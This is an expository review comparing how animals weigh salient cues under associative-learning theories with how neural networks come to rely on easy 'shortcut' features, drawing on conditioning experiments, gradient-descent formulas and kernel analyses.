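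$$V_{\text{shared}} = \frac{1/\alpha_{\text{go}} - 1/\alpha_{\text{no-go}}}{1/\alpha_{\text{shared}} + 1/\alpha_{\text{go}} + 1/\alpha_{\text{no-go}}}$$

With a salience of 0.1 for a small spot and 0.2 for a large one, the shared spot's associative strength ends up at 0.2 if the no-go spot is larger and at −0.2 if the go spot is larger. When the shared spot appears alone, the mice should therefore lick only if the no-go spot was the larger one.

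| Larger spot | Calculated strength of shared spot | Licking to shared spot alone |
|---|---|---|
| No-go | 0.2 | 84% (6 mice) |
| Go | −0.2 | 2% (7 mice) |

The mice behaved as the formula predicted. The shared spot appeared on every trial in both groups, so its relation to water was the same. When the go spot was large, the mice associated licking with it and hardly at all with the shared spot. When the no-go spot was large, the shared spot made the mice lick and the no-go spot stopped them. The formula predicts only the direction of the difference, not its size, and the samples were small, but 84% against 2% is hard to attribute to chance.

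This experiment is the strongest answer to the circularity objection, because the experimenters chose which spot would be more salient before training began. It also shows that learning speed has a weakness as a measure of salience. The two groups took a similar number of trials to complete the main phase of learning (averages of 212 and 260, not significantly different), even though they had learned to use the shared spot in opposite ways. Ceballo and colleagues attribute the similar speeds to the early training, in which the shared spot had already formed strong connections.

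Recruitment has been shown to work only within the auditory cortex. The study did not compare a sound with a light, so it doesn't say how activity in the auditory cortex should be weighed against activity in the visual cortex. Ceballo and colleagues also mention a likely exception: the calls of mouse pups are extremely salient to mothers but produce little cortical activity. They suggest that strong existing connections may make up for the weak response. A measure of salience may therefore need to include how a cue's neurons are already connected as well as how many of them fire. (A network's closest equivalent to recruitment is probably extractability, which is also measurable before the training of interest.)

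### The same cue with a different outcome

A cue's salience can't be measured from the cue alone if it depends on what follows the cue, as it did for flavour in Garcia and Koelling's experiment with illness and shock.

In 1973, Foree and LoLordo found a similar reversal in pigeons, with the two cues in direct competition. The pigeons learned to press a treadle when a red light and a tone came on together, some to get food and others to avoid a shock. When the experimenters later presented each cue separately, the birds trained with food pressed mainly in response to the light, and those trained with shock mainly in response to the tone.

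A single salience value for each cue can't produce this reversal. The 1972 formula has a learning rate for the outcome, β, but it multiplies the gains of both cues equally. If the light has a salience of 0.4 and the tone 0.1, the light will gain associative strength four times as fast as the tone whether β is 0.5 or 0.05. To reverse the order, the formula would need a separate salience, α, for each combination of cue and outcome.

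The effects of experience can also be specific to an outcome. Sosa and Treviño describe an experiment in which Killcross and Balleine repeatedly presented a cue to hungry or thirsty rats, with nothing following it. Rats that had been exposed to the cue while hungry were later slow to learn that it signalled food, and those exposed to it while thirsty were slow to learn that it signalled water. Their state during the later training mattered much less than whether their earlier state matched the outcome.

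Ceballo and colleagues measured recruitment with no outcome present and then trained every mouse with water. Their ranking of the sounds might not hold for mice learning to avoid a shock. Anyone using salience to predict which cue an animal will learn should measure it with the outcome used in training, or at least check that the ranking holds for that outcome.

### Does attention go to good predictors or uncertain ones?

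Salience also changes as an animal learns, and two influential theories disagree about the direction. Nicholas Mackintosh proposed in 1975 that animals pay more attention to a cue if it predicts the outcome better than the other cues present. In his theory, α for cue A rises when

$$|\lambda - V_A| < |\lambda - V_X|$$

and falls otherwise, where $V_X$ is the strength of all the other cues present. The change in a cue's strength is $\alpha_A(\lambda - V_A)$, so each cue has its own prediction error instead of sharing one. Cues compete only for attention.

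Mackintosh gave the direction of the change in α but not its exact size. *The mathematics behind MAC1975* presents a version in which α changes in proportion to the difference between the two errors. If cue A has a strength of 0.8, the other cues total 0.3 and λ is 1, the errors are 0.2 and 0.7, so α for cue A rises by an amount proportional to their difference, 0.5.

Pearce and Hall argued for nearly the opposite. An animal has no need to keep studying a cue whose consequences it already knows, so attention should go to cues that were recently followed by a surprise. Their rule for trial *n* is

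$$\alpha_A^{\,n} = \left|\lambda^{\,n-1} - \Sigma V^{\,n-1}\right|, \qquad \Delta V_A^{\,n} = S_A \, \alpha_A^{\,n} \, \lambda^{\,n}$$

where $S_A$ depends on the cue's intensity. Attention on each trial therefore equals the size of the prediction error on the trial before.

Both theories hold that the outcome of one trial changes attention on the next, and one experiment supports this. In 1977, Mackintosh, Bygrave and Picton taught rats that a light signalled a shock, then added a tone. On the first trial with both cues, some rats received an unexpected second shock ten seconds after the first. They learned no more about the tone from that trial than the other rats did, but they learned more on the following trial.

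The theories make different predictions when a cue has predicted an outcome perfectly and the outcome then changes. Suppose a tone signals a weak shock until the tone's associative strength reaches 0.4, the most that the weak shock can support. Then the shock becomes stronger, with λ = 1. Mackintosh's rule predicts fast learning, because the tone has been the best predictor and its α has risen. In Pearce and Hall's rule, α is |0.4 − 0.4| = 0, so the rat learns nothing from the first strong shock.

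Hall and Pearce ran this experiment in 1979. They paired a weak shock with the tone for some rats and with a light for others, then paired the tone with a strong shock for both groups. The rats first trained with the tone were slower to learn that it signalled the strong shock, even though it already had some associative strength for them.

The rule also predicts that if the tone comes on once without a shock before the strong shocks begin, the error is |0 − 0.4| = 0.4 and the rat attends to the tone again. Oddly, trials that ought to teach the rat that the tone is safe should therefore help it learn that the tone signals a strong shock. Pearce and Hall tested this with two shock-free presentations, and the rats then learned as readily as those that had started with the light.

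Other results favour Mackintosh. Alcalá and colleagues describe an experiment in which one group of pigeons first learned which colours signalled reward, and another group learned which line orientations did. Both groups were then trained on new colours, and the birds that had started with colours learned faster. The useful colours had apparently drawn their attention to colour in general. Pearce and Hall's rule alone would not predict this, because the first set of colours had become fully predictive.

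The two theories also differ on cues that sometimes fail. *Reward Draws the Eye, Uncertainty Holds the Eye* explains that in Mackintosh's theory, cues followed by reward 0% or 100% of the time get more attention, while in Pearce and Hall's, a cue followed by reward half the time gets more. Shortcuts are often imperfect, so the theories have different implications for them. A noticeable but unreliable cue should lose attention to a better one if Mackintosh is right, but its failures could keep attention on it if Pearce and Hall are.

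Studies of people have found that both association strength and uncertainty affect attention. *Attentional Bias for Uncertain Cues of Shock in Human Fear Conditioning* reports that how often people looked at a cue depended only on how strongly it was associated with a shock, while how long they looked also depended on how uncertain the shock was. The review *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* concludes that inconsistent reward cues attract more attention than fully predictive ones in both animals and people, and Pearson's distractor experiments support this conclusion.

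Both effects may be real. Sosa and Treviño favour a model by Esber and Haselgrove in which a cue gains salience from every significant outcome it has come to predict, including the absence of an expected reward. A cue sometimes followed by food and sometimes by nothing therefore gains salience from both outcomes. This model can fit more results than either older theory, but it has more parameters, and an experimenter must know what the animal has already learned to use it.

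None of this ranks cues that an animal has never encountered. Mackintosh assumed that the starting value of α depends only on a cue's intensity, while Pearce and Hall did not specify it. For new cues, both theories therefore still need an independent measure such as intensity or recruitment.

### Changing which cue people rely on

Alcalá and colleagues tested whether experience with one set of cues can protect new cues of the same kind from overshadowing. In a second experiment with 240 people, one group first learned a task in which only colour predicted the shock. For another group only the character predicted it, and for a third the combination of the two did. All three groups then learned about new colours and new characters, as in the first experiment.

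Training with characters had the clearest effect. For the signs that led to shock, the new characters were not reliably overshadowed, while the new colours were heavily overshadowed. After training with colours, both kinds of cue were overshadowed, but colours less so than characters. In the third group, both were overshadowed about equally. Making characters relevant had therefore reversed the advantage that colours had in the first experiment.

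The analysis included only people who said afterwards that they had used the strategy their training encouraged. The paper reports 142 such people, but its statistics imply 150. Someone who reports using the characters is likely to have learned about them regardless of training, so this selection probably exaggerates the effect. Even so, 61% of those trained with characters said they had relied mainly on characters, compared with 8% (8 of 99) in the first experiment, who had no such training. The two experiments differed in other ways, but a gap that large suggests that the training changed which cue people used.

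A ranking based on the cues alone can therefore be wrong for learners with certain histories. A researcher who measured only how easy the colours and characters were to learn would have predicted that every learner would rely on colour.

### Predicting overshadowing with a classifier

In a Georgia Tech thesis, Amirali tried to avoid choosing a single measure by training random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, on several features at once. In the version that reached 94.4% accuracy on the landmark tasks, landmark size had the same problem as closeness, because only people with small or medium landmarks could count as overshadowed. The 28.7% importance the classifier gave to size is therefore not independent evidence that salience matters.

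With median-based labels, Amirali classified 44 of 72 people correctly (61.1%), compared with 36 expected from guessing. These labels are also a poor measure of overshadowing, since they would put about half the participants in the overshadowed class even if no cues competed. The most important input by far, at 71.9%, was how long people took to find the goal during training. This time can't be known before training, and it may mostly reflect how good each person was at the task.

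The classifier for delayed outcomes correctly classified eight of the nine people it was tested on. But Amirali had defined overshadowing as a greater response to the compound than to the single cue, and these two responses were the classifier's most informative inputs, so it was largely recovering that definition. A combined model reached 92.5% on 80 people, of whom 66 showed no overshadowing, so always guessing "no" would have scored 82.5%. The model's inputs included test scores, which Amirali had also used to decide who showed overshadowing in the landmark tasks.

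A fair test would use only what an experimenter knows before training, such as the landmarks' size and position, and would define overshadowing without using size or position. It would also have the classifier predict groups from experiments it had never seen. Amirali instead split people from the same experiments at random and gave the landmark classifiers the experiment's identity as an input.

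## Which features do neural networks prefer, and why?

Neural networks tend to prefer features that a simple function can pick out or that make up a large part of the input, sometimes even when a more predictive feature is present. There are two main explanations. One is that training reduces error fastest by using the easy features, which leaves little error to drive learning of the others. The other is that most settings of a network's parameters produce simple functions, so training is likely to end at a simple function. A different network design, more data or a different order of training can weaken the preference, and a few experiments have found the opposite preference.

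### What "simple" means

*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) notes that researchers use several notions of simplicity that are not equivalent. Under a geometric notion, a feature is simple if one straight cut through the inputs separates the classes, and complex if the boundary needs many pieces.

Another notion of simplicity is low frequency. A function has low frequency if its output changes slowly as the input changes, and high frequency if small input changes flip the output back and forth. Networks often learn low-frequency functions first, which researchers call spectral bias. *Position* (2026) distinguishes this from networks' tendency to learn the statistics of the data in a certain order, first how the classes differ on average, then how the input values vary together, and only later more intricate patterns.

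Simplicity can also mean a short description. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Nobody can compute this length in general, so researchers approximate it, for example by the size of the smallest network that can learn the function.

Finally, a feature may be easy to learn because its signal is large, for example because it covers many pixels or its values vary over a wide range. Signal size is a property of the input, not of the function being learned.

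These notions of simplicity can disagree. Whether a 32-bit string contains an odd number of ones takes one sentence to describe, but flipping any bit changes the answer, so the function is far from linear and has a high frequency. A large patch and a small patch may need the same kind of decision boundary and still differ greatly in signal strength. A prediction that a network will prefer the simpler feature therefore means little unless it specifies which notion of simplicity it uses.

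### Three early experiments

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) used the geometric notion of simplicity. Its inputs had 50 features, and each predicted the label perfectly. One feature needed a single cut to separate the classes, because its positive values always went with one class and its negative values with the other. The other 49 arranged the classes in five alternating bands, which take four cuts to separate.

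After training, the researchers shuffled a feature's values among examples to break its link with the label. They measured how well the network's outputs still separated the classes, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Shuffling the single-cut feature lowered the score to 0.5, while shuffling all 49 banded features left it at 1.0. The networks could learn the bands, since they used them to classify perfectly once the researchers removed the single-cut feature.

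The preference persisted even when it reduced accuracy. In another dataset, the single-cut feature was right only 95% of the time, while every seven-band feature was always right. Small networks still relied entirely on the single-cut feature and scored about 95% on new examples, even after a search over learning rates and other training settings.

Shah and colleagues also joined images from two standard datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR (small photos). A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks made no use of the photos. One of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photos alone, so the photos were informative, although the digits predicted the label slightly better in practice.

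Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, varied how well an easy feature predicted the label, while a hard feature matched the label 90% of the time. A single linear layer could compute the easy feature but not the hard one, which required an exclusive-or (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). The network relied on the hard feature when the easy one was barely predictive, but already preferred the easy one when it matched the label only 80% of the time. The network had just 256 training examples, so more data might have changed the point at which its preference switched.

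They also trained networks on pictures of coloured, textured shapes in which two features predicted the label equally well. Afterwards, a linear classifier could read colour from the network's internal activity more accurately than shape, and shape more accurately than texture. The same order held in the untrained network. But when only one feature predicted the label perfectly, training always strengthened that feature or left it at its ceiling, even if an easier feature agreed with it in 90% of images.

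Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained networks on pictures in which colour, size, shape and orientation each identified the class perfectly. They then tested the networks on pictures in which the cues indicated different classes. All three types of network strongly preferred colour, with an accuracy near 100% when answers were scored by colour. One type, a ResNet (an image network whose layers add to their input instead of replacing it), also used the other cues somewhat.

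To measure description length, Scimeca and colleagues looked for the smallest ResNet that could memorise each cue. Colour took about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600, shape 17,600 and orientation more than 273,000. The ResNet favoured the cues in the same order. A random ranking of four cues would match it one time in 24, so the agreement is only suggestive. On photos of faces, the networks favoured ethnicity over gender and age. None of the three fully explained their accuracy, so the networks probably also relied on a cue that nobody had labelled.

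### Changing availability without changing predictivity

In these early studies, a preferred feature could differ from competing features in several ways at once. Colour, for example, takes few parameters to learn and also fills the whole object. Hermann and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which they could set predictivity and availability separately.

Each example has a label *y* of +1 or −1 and two hidden values, $z_s$ for the potential shortcut and $z_c$ for the core feature. Each value comes from a bell curve centred on the positive side for one label and the negative side for the other:

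$$z_i \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_i,\, 1), \qquad \rho_i = P\big(y = \operatorname{sign}(z_i)\big)$$

The predictivity $\rho_i$ is how often the sign of the value matches the label. A centre μ of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 0.9, and 1.04 gives 0.85. Within each class, the two values have a correlation of 0.6.

The network never receives these two values directly. It receives 100 numbers that mix them:

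$$x = \alpha_s z_s w_s + \alpha_c z_c w_c$$

Here $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random vectors of length 1, and α is the *amplification*. Amplifying the shortcut by a factor of 64 adds no information about the label, and a network could cancel the difference by giving the core feature 64 times the weight. The second way to change availability is *nesting*, which passes a feature through several layers of a random nonlinear network before adding it to the input. The trained network must undo those layers to recover the feature.

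To measure reliance, the researchers presented each trained network with a grid of *n* = 900 combinations of the two values and recorded its classifications, $\hat{y}$ (1 for the positive class, 0 for the negative):

$$\text{reliance} = \frac{2}{n}\left(\Big|\sum_j \hat{y}_j \operatorname{sign}(z_{s,j})\Big| - \Big|\sum_j \hat{y}_j \operatorname{sign}(z_{c,j})\Big|\right)$$

A network's reliance on the shortcut is 1 if it uses only the shortcut, 0 if it uses the shortcut and the core feature equally, and −1 if it uses only the core feature. Its *shortcut bias* is its reliance minus that of the best possible classifier.

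When the shortcut's predictivity is 0.85 and the core feature's is 0.9, the best classifier weights the core feature about two and a half times as heavily as the shortcut. It is right about 90.7% of the time, compared with 90% for the core feature alone. Its reliance score, measured on this grid, is about −0.67, so a network with a small positive bias could still depend mostly on the core feature.

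Hermann and colleagues trained networks with eight hidden layers on 3,200 examples and averaged the results of ten runs. When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks relied too much on the amplified one. They also had a shortcut bias when the shortcut had a predictivity of 0.85 and was amplified 64 times as much as the core feature. With enough amplification, a network could rely more on the less predictive feature than on the more predictive one.

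On the same 64-times dataset, deeper networks had a larger bias. The bias also depended on the activation function, which each unit applies to its summed input. Networks with a linear activation had little bias. Those with tanh (an S-shaped curve) or ReLU (which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged) had more, and one hidden layer of such units was enough to produce the bias. Like amplification, nesting affected which feature networks preferred. They favored a shallowly embedded feature over a deeply embedded one of the same amplitude.

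### Object size and image backgrounds

Hermann and colleagues then encoded the same two values in images, using a circle's colour for the shortcut and a square's colour for the core feature. The same kind of rule could therefore be used to decode both. They now defined availability as the number of pixels each object covered. When the two features were equally predictive, a ResNet's shortcut bias grew with the size of the circle. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the bias persisted even if the circle's colour was less predictive than the square's.

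This may help explain why image classifiers so often rely on backgrounds, which usually cover more pixels than the object in front. Hermann and colleagues tested the idea on Waterbirds, a dataset that pastes waterbirds and landbirds onto pictures of water or land. They fixed the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and varied the background's. As the background became more predictive, the network classified birds on the wrong background much less accurately. The best possible classifier's accuracy would have changed far less, because the bird alone was almost always enough to identify the class.

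Enlarging the bird, removing parts of the background or turning the background grey all made the network depend more on the bird. The changes had the same effect on a network already trained on a large image collection when the researchers retrained only its final layer. But these tests separate availability from predictivity less cleanly than the circles and squares did, because removing parts of a lake makes the lake smaller and may also make it harder to tell that the picture contains water.

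Blurring the background, which removes its high frequencies, had the same effect. If networks did not use fine detail, blurring should have made little difference. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) found a preference more in line with spectral bias. In tasks that depend on texture, networks relied on a few low-frequency components even though the many high-frequency components predicted the label better. Low frequencies may be an advantage in some tasks, but the blurring result suggests that they don't explain the availability of every background.

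### Why networks learn some features faster

A training step that corrects a network's output on one example also changes its output on others. The *neural tangent kernel*, which Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018, measures how much. For examples *x* and *x′*, it is

$$K(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x')$$

where *f* is the network's output and θ stands for its parameters. The kernel is large when the two outputs depend on the parameters in the same way, so that raising one raises the other.

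In an extremely wide network, the kernel stays nearly constant during training. A mathematician can then split it into separate patterns, or eigenvectors. Each pattern assigns a number to every training example, roughly +1 for pictures with water and −1 for pictures with land, for instance. Its eigenvalue λ measures how strongly the examples reinforce one another when the network learns that pattern. For training with squared error, Lim and colleagues give the error that remains along a pattern after time *t*:

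$$\text{error}(t) = e^{-\eta \lambda t} \times \text{error}(0)$$

where η is the learning rate. If η is 0.1, a pattern with an eigenvalue of 10 is far ahead of one with an eigenvalue of 1 for most of training:

| Training time | Error left, λ = 10 | Error left, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 90% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 61% |
| 50 | almost 0 | 0.7% |

A large signal raises the eigenvalue. In a linear network, the kernel is proportional to the dot product of the two inputs, and each feature's contribution to the kernel is proportional to the square of its amplification. Amplifying a feature by a factor of 64 therefore multiplies its contribution by 4,096. Lim and colleagues show that the eigenvalue also rises when more of the training examples share the feature. A background that appears behind 95% of the waterbirds therefore has a higher eigenvalue both because it is large and because it is common.

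Lim and colleagues found the same pattern in small nonlinear image networks. The components with the largest eigenvalues responded to a patch in the corner of digit images, to the background in Waterbirds, and to the edges of the face or the background in a hair-colour task. Enlarging the corner patch from one pixel to seven by seven increased its availability, which they measure as alignment with the large-eigenvalue components. For the photo datasets, they identified the shortcuts by inspecting a trained network's mistakes, so their result helps explain known shortcuts but did not predict them.

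### Why the slower feature may never catch up

Faster learning alone doesn't explain why a network keeps relying on a shortcut. In the table, the slower pattern takes ten times as long to learn, but the network does eventually learn it.

Classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy loss, whose gradient shrinks as the network becomes confident, as it does in Bradley-Terry training. Suppose a linear classifier has two features that both predict the label perfectly, one with three times the amplitude of the other. Each training step raises a feature's weight in proportion to its amplitude, and the feature's contribution to the output is its weight times its amplitude. The larger feature therefore contributes nine times as much to the output throughout training.

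When the output reaches 4, the larger feature contributes 3.6 of it and the smaller one 0.4. The gradient has fallen from 0.5 to 0.018 by then, so learning has almost stopped, although the smaller feature alone could have brought the output to 4. If the two features later disagree, the classifier predicts, with 96% confidence, the class indicated by the larger one.

Researchers call this effect *gradient starvation*, and Pezeshki and colleagues published a theory of it in 2021. As Hermann and colleagues describe it, the theory explains how training with cross-entropy can capture some predictive features and miss others. The theory also defines a "strength" that determines which features dominate, but it combines predictivity with availability, so it can't separate the two.

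Starvation isn't the only reason that shortcuts last. Lim and colleagues analysed a penalty that stops a classifier from growing ever more confident. As the penalty becomes very strong, the classifier's boundary approaches the one that squared error would give, and that boundary can favour the shortcut too. For a linear network trained to the end with squared error, the final weight on a feature is

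$$w = \frac{\pi m}{\sigma^2 + \pi m^2}$$

where π is the share of examples in clusters along that feature's direction, *m* is the distance of those clusters from the origin, and σ² is the average spread within clusters. The formula assumes that the different features point in perpendicular directions.

Suppose 95% of examples lie along the shortcut's direction and 5% along the core feature's, with *m* = 1. If σ² is 0.5, the final weights are 0.66 for the shortcut and 0.09 for the core feature, a ratio of about seven. If σ² is 0.001, they are almost equal, at 1.00 and 0.98. When the data are scattered, a larger weight on the core feature would help the rare examples but add noise to the output on all the others, so training keeps that weight small.

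This is the best fit a linear network can achieve under squared error, so it may not count as a bias by Hermann and colleagues' definition. It would still be a problem for a developer who wants the network to work on the rare examples.

The formula also limits what eigenvalues can reveal about the finished network. Moving the clusters further from the origin raises the eigenvalue but can lower the final weight. Lim and colleagues mention this as a weakness of their approach. (It may matter less than it sounds, because the smaller weight then multiplies a larger input.)

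Hermann and colleagues used the kernel to ask how amplification interacts with predictivity in networks with one hidden layer. They proved that a linear network is equally sensitive to both features, whatever their amplification. For a ReLU network, the difference in sensitivity between features 1 and 2 has the same sign as

$$\alpha_1^2 \mu_1^2 - \alpha_2^2 \mu_2^2$$

The network is therefore more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of amplification and μ, where μ increases with predictivity. If the shortcut has a predictivity of 0.85 and the core feature 0.9, the network becomes more sensitive to the shortcut once the shortcut's amplification is about 1.24 times the core feature's.

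The formula gives only the direction of the difference. The two features have equal values for the first eight derivatives used to measure sensitivity and differ only in the ninth, so crossing that threshold may have no visible effect. The proof also assumes an extremely wide network, replaces the ReLU kernel with an approximation and treats the spread within each class as small. In the experiments, that spread was about as large as the distance from each class's centre to the boundary. Lim and colleagues call the small-spread assumption risky, and their example shows that spread can change the answer. Hermann and colleagues conclude that shortcut bias is an inevitable consequence of nonlinear networks, but for ordinary networks the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

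### Simple functions fill more of the parameter space

The second explanation starts before training. Choose all of a network's parameters at random and look at the function that results. Many different settings produce the same function, and some functions come up far more often than others. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) credits Valle-Pérez and colleagues with showing that the common functions tend to be simple. Scimeca and colleagues give the relationship as

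$$p(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

where *p(f)* is the probability of obtaining function *f*, *K(f)* is its approximate Kolmogorov complexity, and *a* and *b* are constants. If *a* is 1, ten extra bits of complexity lower the ceiling on a function's probability by a factor of about 1,000. It is only a ceiling, so a complex function must be rare, but a simple one need not be common.

Suppose a rule based on colour and a rule based on orientation both fit the training data. If far more parameter settings produce the colour rule, training will probably reach one of those settings first, even if the training method is not biased toward either rule.

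Scimeca and colleagues trained networks to use one particular cue, shifted their parameters in a random direction, and then trained them again on data where each cue predicted the label. Networks that had used colour returned to colour even after large shifts, while those that had used shape, size or orientation gradually switched to colour as the shifts grew. They also found a path through parameter space from a colour network to an orientation network along which every network still fit the training data. Most of the networks on the path used colour.

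This supports the idea that colour solutions take up more of the parameter space, but a few paths and random shifts sample only a tiny part of that space. Stability also didn't perfectly match the number of parameters needed to learn each feature. Networks that used shape were more stable than those that used size, although size took fewer parameters to learn.

Description length also does little to explain the effect of amplifying a feature, since multiplying it by 64 barely lengthens its description. The parameter-space argument might still apply in another form, because a randomly chosen network will respond more to a larger input. But that explanation depends on signal size, which the kernel account already describes.

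### When the preference weakens or reverses

If the preference comes from the parameter space, changing the network's components should change it even when the training method stays the same. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* by changing the activation function. They report that an earlier paper, *Neural Redshift* (2024), had traced much of the bias in standard networks to ReLU, and that widening a network did not change the bias.

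The researchers used an outer training loop to design an activation function rather than choosing another standard one. They trained a network, measured its accuracy on held-out data, adjusted the function's shape and repeated the process from new random weights. On ordinary image classification, a search that started from ReLU produced a function much like GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU already in wide use. This similarity suggests that ReLU's biases suit ordinary images.

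They then used pictures that combined digits and photos, as Shah and colleagues had, but with ten classes. A ReLU network relied entirely on the digits. When only the photo was informative, it did no better than the 10% expected from guessing. With an activation function designed for the photos, the same kind of network used the photos much more, which shows that a network's preference depends on its design as well as on the features. However, the design process had access to validation data in which only the photos predicted the label, so this isn't a way to avoid a shortcut that nobody knows about.

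With enough further training, though, the networks went back to relying mainly on the digits, so the activation function changed only which feature they favoured at first.

The training method can also affect which features a network prefers. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* describes a result in which training on small random batches shrank a network's weights on irrelevant inputs, while training on all the data at once did so only with an added penalty. Neither the architecture nor the training method seems to fully explain the preference.

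In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) studied features that did not compete. They trained a network to report an easy feature (the value of one input) and a hard one (whether the sum of four other inputs was odd) through separate outputs. It learned both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for much more of the variation in its internal activity.

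Learning order explained only part of the gap, which narrowed but did not close when the researchers taught the network the hard feature first. A network can also represent a hard feature in more ways, because it can combine the same four inputs differently. Once the researchers counted every pattern of those inputs, the gap disappeared for networks that had learned the hard feature first, and some of these networks had a slight bias towards it. *Representation biases* (2025), a later review, also concludes that learning order is only part of the explanation.

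Other influences had little to do with complexity. Features present in only 10% of the examples took up less of the network's activity than equally difficult features present in half of them. In transformers that output several features in sequence, earlier features generally took up more. In ResNets, shape took up more of the activity than colour, although the networks learned colour most easily and shape most slowly. When the pictures contained three objects and the task was slightly different, colour and texture again took up more than shape.

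These experiments measure how strongly a network represents a feature, not how much its decisions rely on it. The ResNets that represented shape so strongly had separate tasks for shape, colour and texture, so the cues did not compete. When Scimeca and colleagues made the cues compete, their ResNet relied on colour. The reversal is therefore weak evidence about shortcuts, but it is a good reason not to assume that a network always represents the easiest feature most strongly.

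The amount of training data also affects which feature a network relies on. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) treats learning as a trade-off between a short description of the rule and a short description of the labels the rule fails to predict. With little data, a simple shortcut gives the shorter total description. As data accumulate, a complex but more accurate feature can shorten the description of the labels enough to offset its own longer description. On a partly artificial benchmark, networks switched features in the order this account predicts. More data should not help, however, if the shortcut predicts every training label, because the complex feature then cannot shorten the description of the labels.

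The networks that ignored the photos in Shah and colleagues' experiment may not represent all networks. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to the same task with a method that treats the highest-ranking components of a network's spectrum as its most important features. This method can reliably find networks that use the photos, the more complex feature, even though ordinary training rarely produces them.

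*Position* raises a more basic possibility, that networks may just learn the most frequent patterns, which happen to be simple in natural data, rather than favour simplicity itself. Language models fit this description early in training, when their predictions follow the overall frequencies of words and then of pairs of neighbouring words. Lim and colleagues' results also fit, since a feature's eigenvalue grew with the share of examples that contained it. But frequency can't explain why the larger object had the advantage in Hermann and colleagues' pictures, since every picture contained both a circle and a square.

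## Do animals and networks favour a cue for the same reason?

Animals and networks favour a cue for partly the same reason. The Rescorla-Wagner rule is a simple form of gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, and a cue's salience corresponds to the size of an input. This explains why animals and networks both learn about a strong cue first, but not why nonlinear networks keep relying on that cue when a better one is available. People and networks also find different cues easy, so a preference in one poorly predicts a preference in the other.

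### The same rule in two notations

A linear predictor multiplies each input $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results to get a prediction *v*. If the outcome is *r*, gradient descent on the squared error $(r-v)^2$ changes each weight after each trial by

$$\Delta w_i = \eta \,(r - v)\, x_i$$

where η is the learning rate. An experimenter who presents one cue by itself measures its whole contribution to the prediction, $V_i = w_i x_i$, and not its weight. Multiplying both sides by $x_i$ shows how that contribution changes:

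$$\Delta V_i = \eta \, x_i^2 \,(r - v)$$

This is the 1972 formula, with η in place of β, *r* in place of λ and $x_i^2$ in place of the salience $\alpha_i$. Doubling a cue's input therefore quadruples its salience. An absent cue has an input of zero, so its weight doesn't change.

The equivalence is well known. Gershman writes the Rescorla-Wagner rule with cue intensities as inputs and notes that it is a case of least mean squares, a method Widrow and Hoff introduced in engineering. The notes *rescorla wagner* describe it as online gradient descent, in which the learner updates its weights after every trial.

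Under the formula, a cue's salience grows in proportion to the number of identical inputs that carry it, if each has its own weight, but with the square of their strength. In Ceballo's experiment, the large light spot activated about 2.5 times as many neurons as the small one, which would make it about 2.5 times as salient if each neuron counts as one input. If the same neurons had fired 2.5 times as strongly instead, the salience would have risen by a factor of 6.25. According to Ceballo and colleagues, researchers usually equate salience with total neural activity, which would be the same in both cases.

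Hoppe, Hendriks and colleagues (2022), in *An exploration of error-driven learning in simple two-layer networks*, prefer to drop the salience parameter. They would give every cue the same learning rate and explain differences in how cues are learned by the inputs and by what the learner already knows. They call salience ill-defined, and argue that adding it to a rule meant to work out which cues matter is "at worst circular". Treating salience as squared input size partly answers this objection, because a researcher can measure an input before training. This is easy in a network, but in an animal it requires something like Ceballo's recordings.

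### How redundant cues share the strength

Suppose that a light and a tone always appear together and food always follows. Both cues see the same error on every trial, so their gains stay in proportion to their saliences. Learning stops when the strengths add up to λ. If both start at zero, each ends with

$$V_i = \lambda \, \frac{\alpha_i}{\sum_j \alpha_j}$$

With saliences of 0.4 and 0.1, the light ends with 80% of the strength and the tone with 20%, at any learning rate small enough for learning to settle. The light's input is only twice as large as the tone's, but a larger input also develops a larger weight, so the light contributes four times as much.

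A 50:50 split, or one that gave all the strength to the tone, would predict the food equally well, so the inputs and the starting point determine which split is learned. For example, if the light starts with a strength of 0.5, only 0.5 is left to share, and the final strengths are 0.9 for the light and 0.1 for the tone.

### What happens when one trial in ten breaks the tie

Now let the light appear alone, without food, on a random 10% of trials. Food still follows the light and tone together on the other 90%. With β = 0.1, the average changes per trial are

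$$\Delta V_{\text{light}} = 0.04\,\big[0.9\,(1 - V_{\text{light}} - V_{\text{tone}}) - 0.1\,V_{\text{light}}\big]$$

$$\Delta V_{\text{tone}} = 0.01 \times 0.9\,(1 - V_{\text{light}} - V_{\text{tone}})$$

Both changes are zero only when the tone has a strength of 1 and the light has a strength of 0. The saliences, 0.4 and 0.1, multiply the right-hand sides, so they affect only how fast the strengths change. Any other positive saliences would lead to the same final strengths.

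Getting there takes a long time. In the documentation of pyndl, a software package for this kind of learning, each update is a linear transformation of the weights. The average learning curve is therefore a sum of exponentials, one for each eigenvalue, as in the kernel analysis of networks. Here the two eigenvalues are about 0.0483 and 0.00075 per trial. Their reciprocals, about 21 and 1,340 trials, are the time constants, or roughly how long each exponential takes to fall to 37% of its initial value.

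| Trials | Light | Tone | Squared error left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.46 | 0.12 | 20% |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 6% |
| 600 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 3% |
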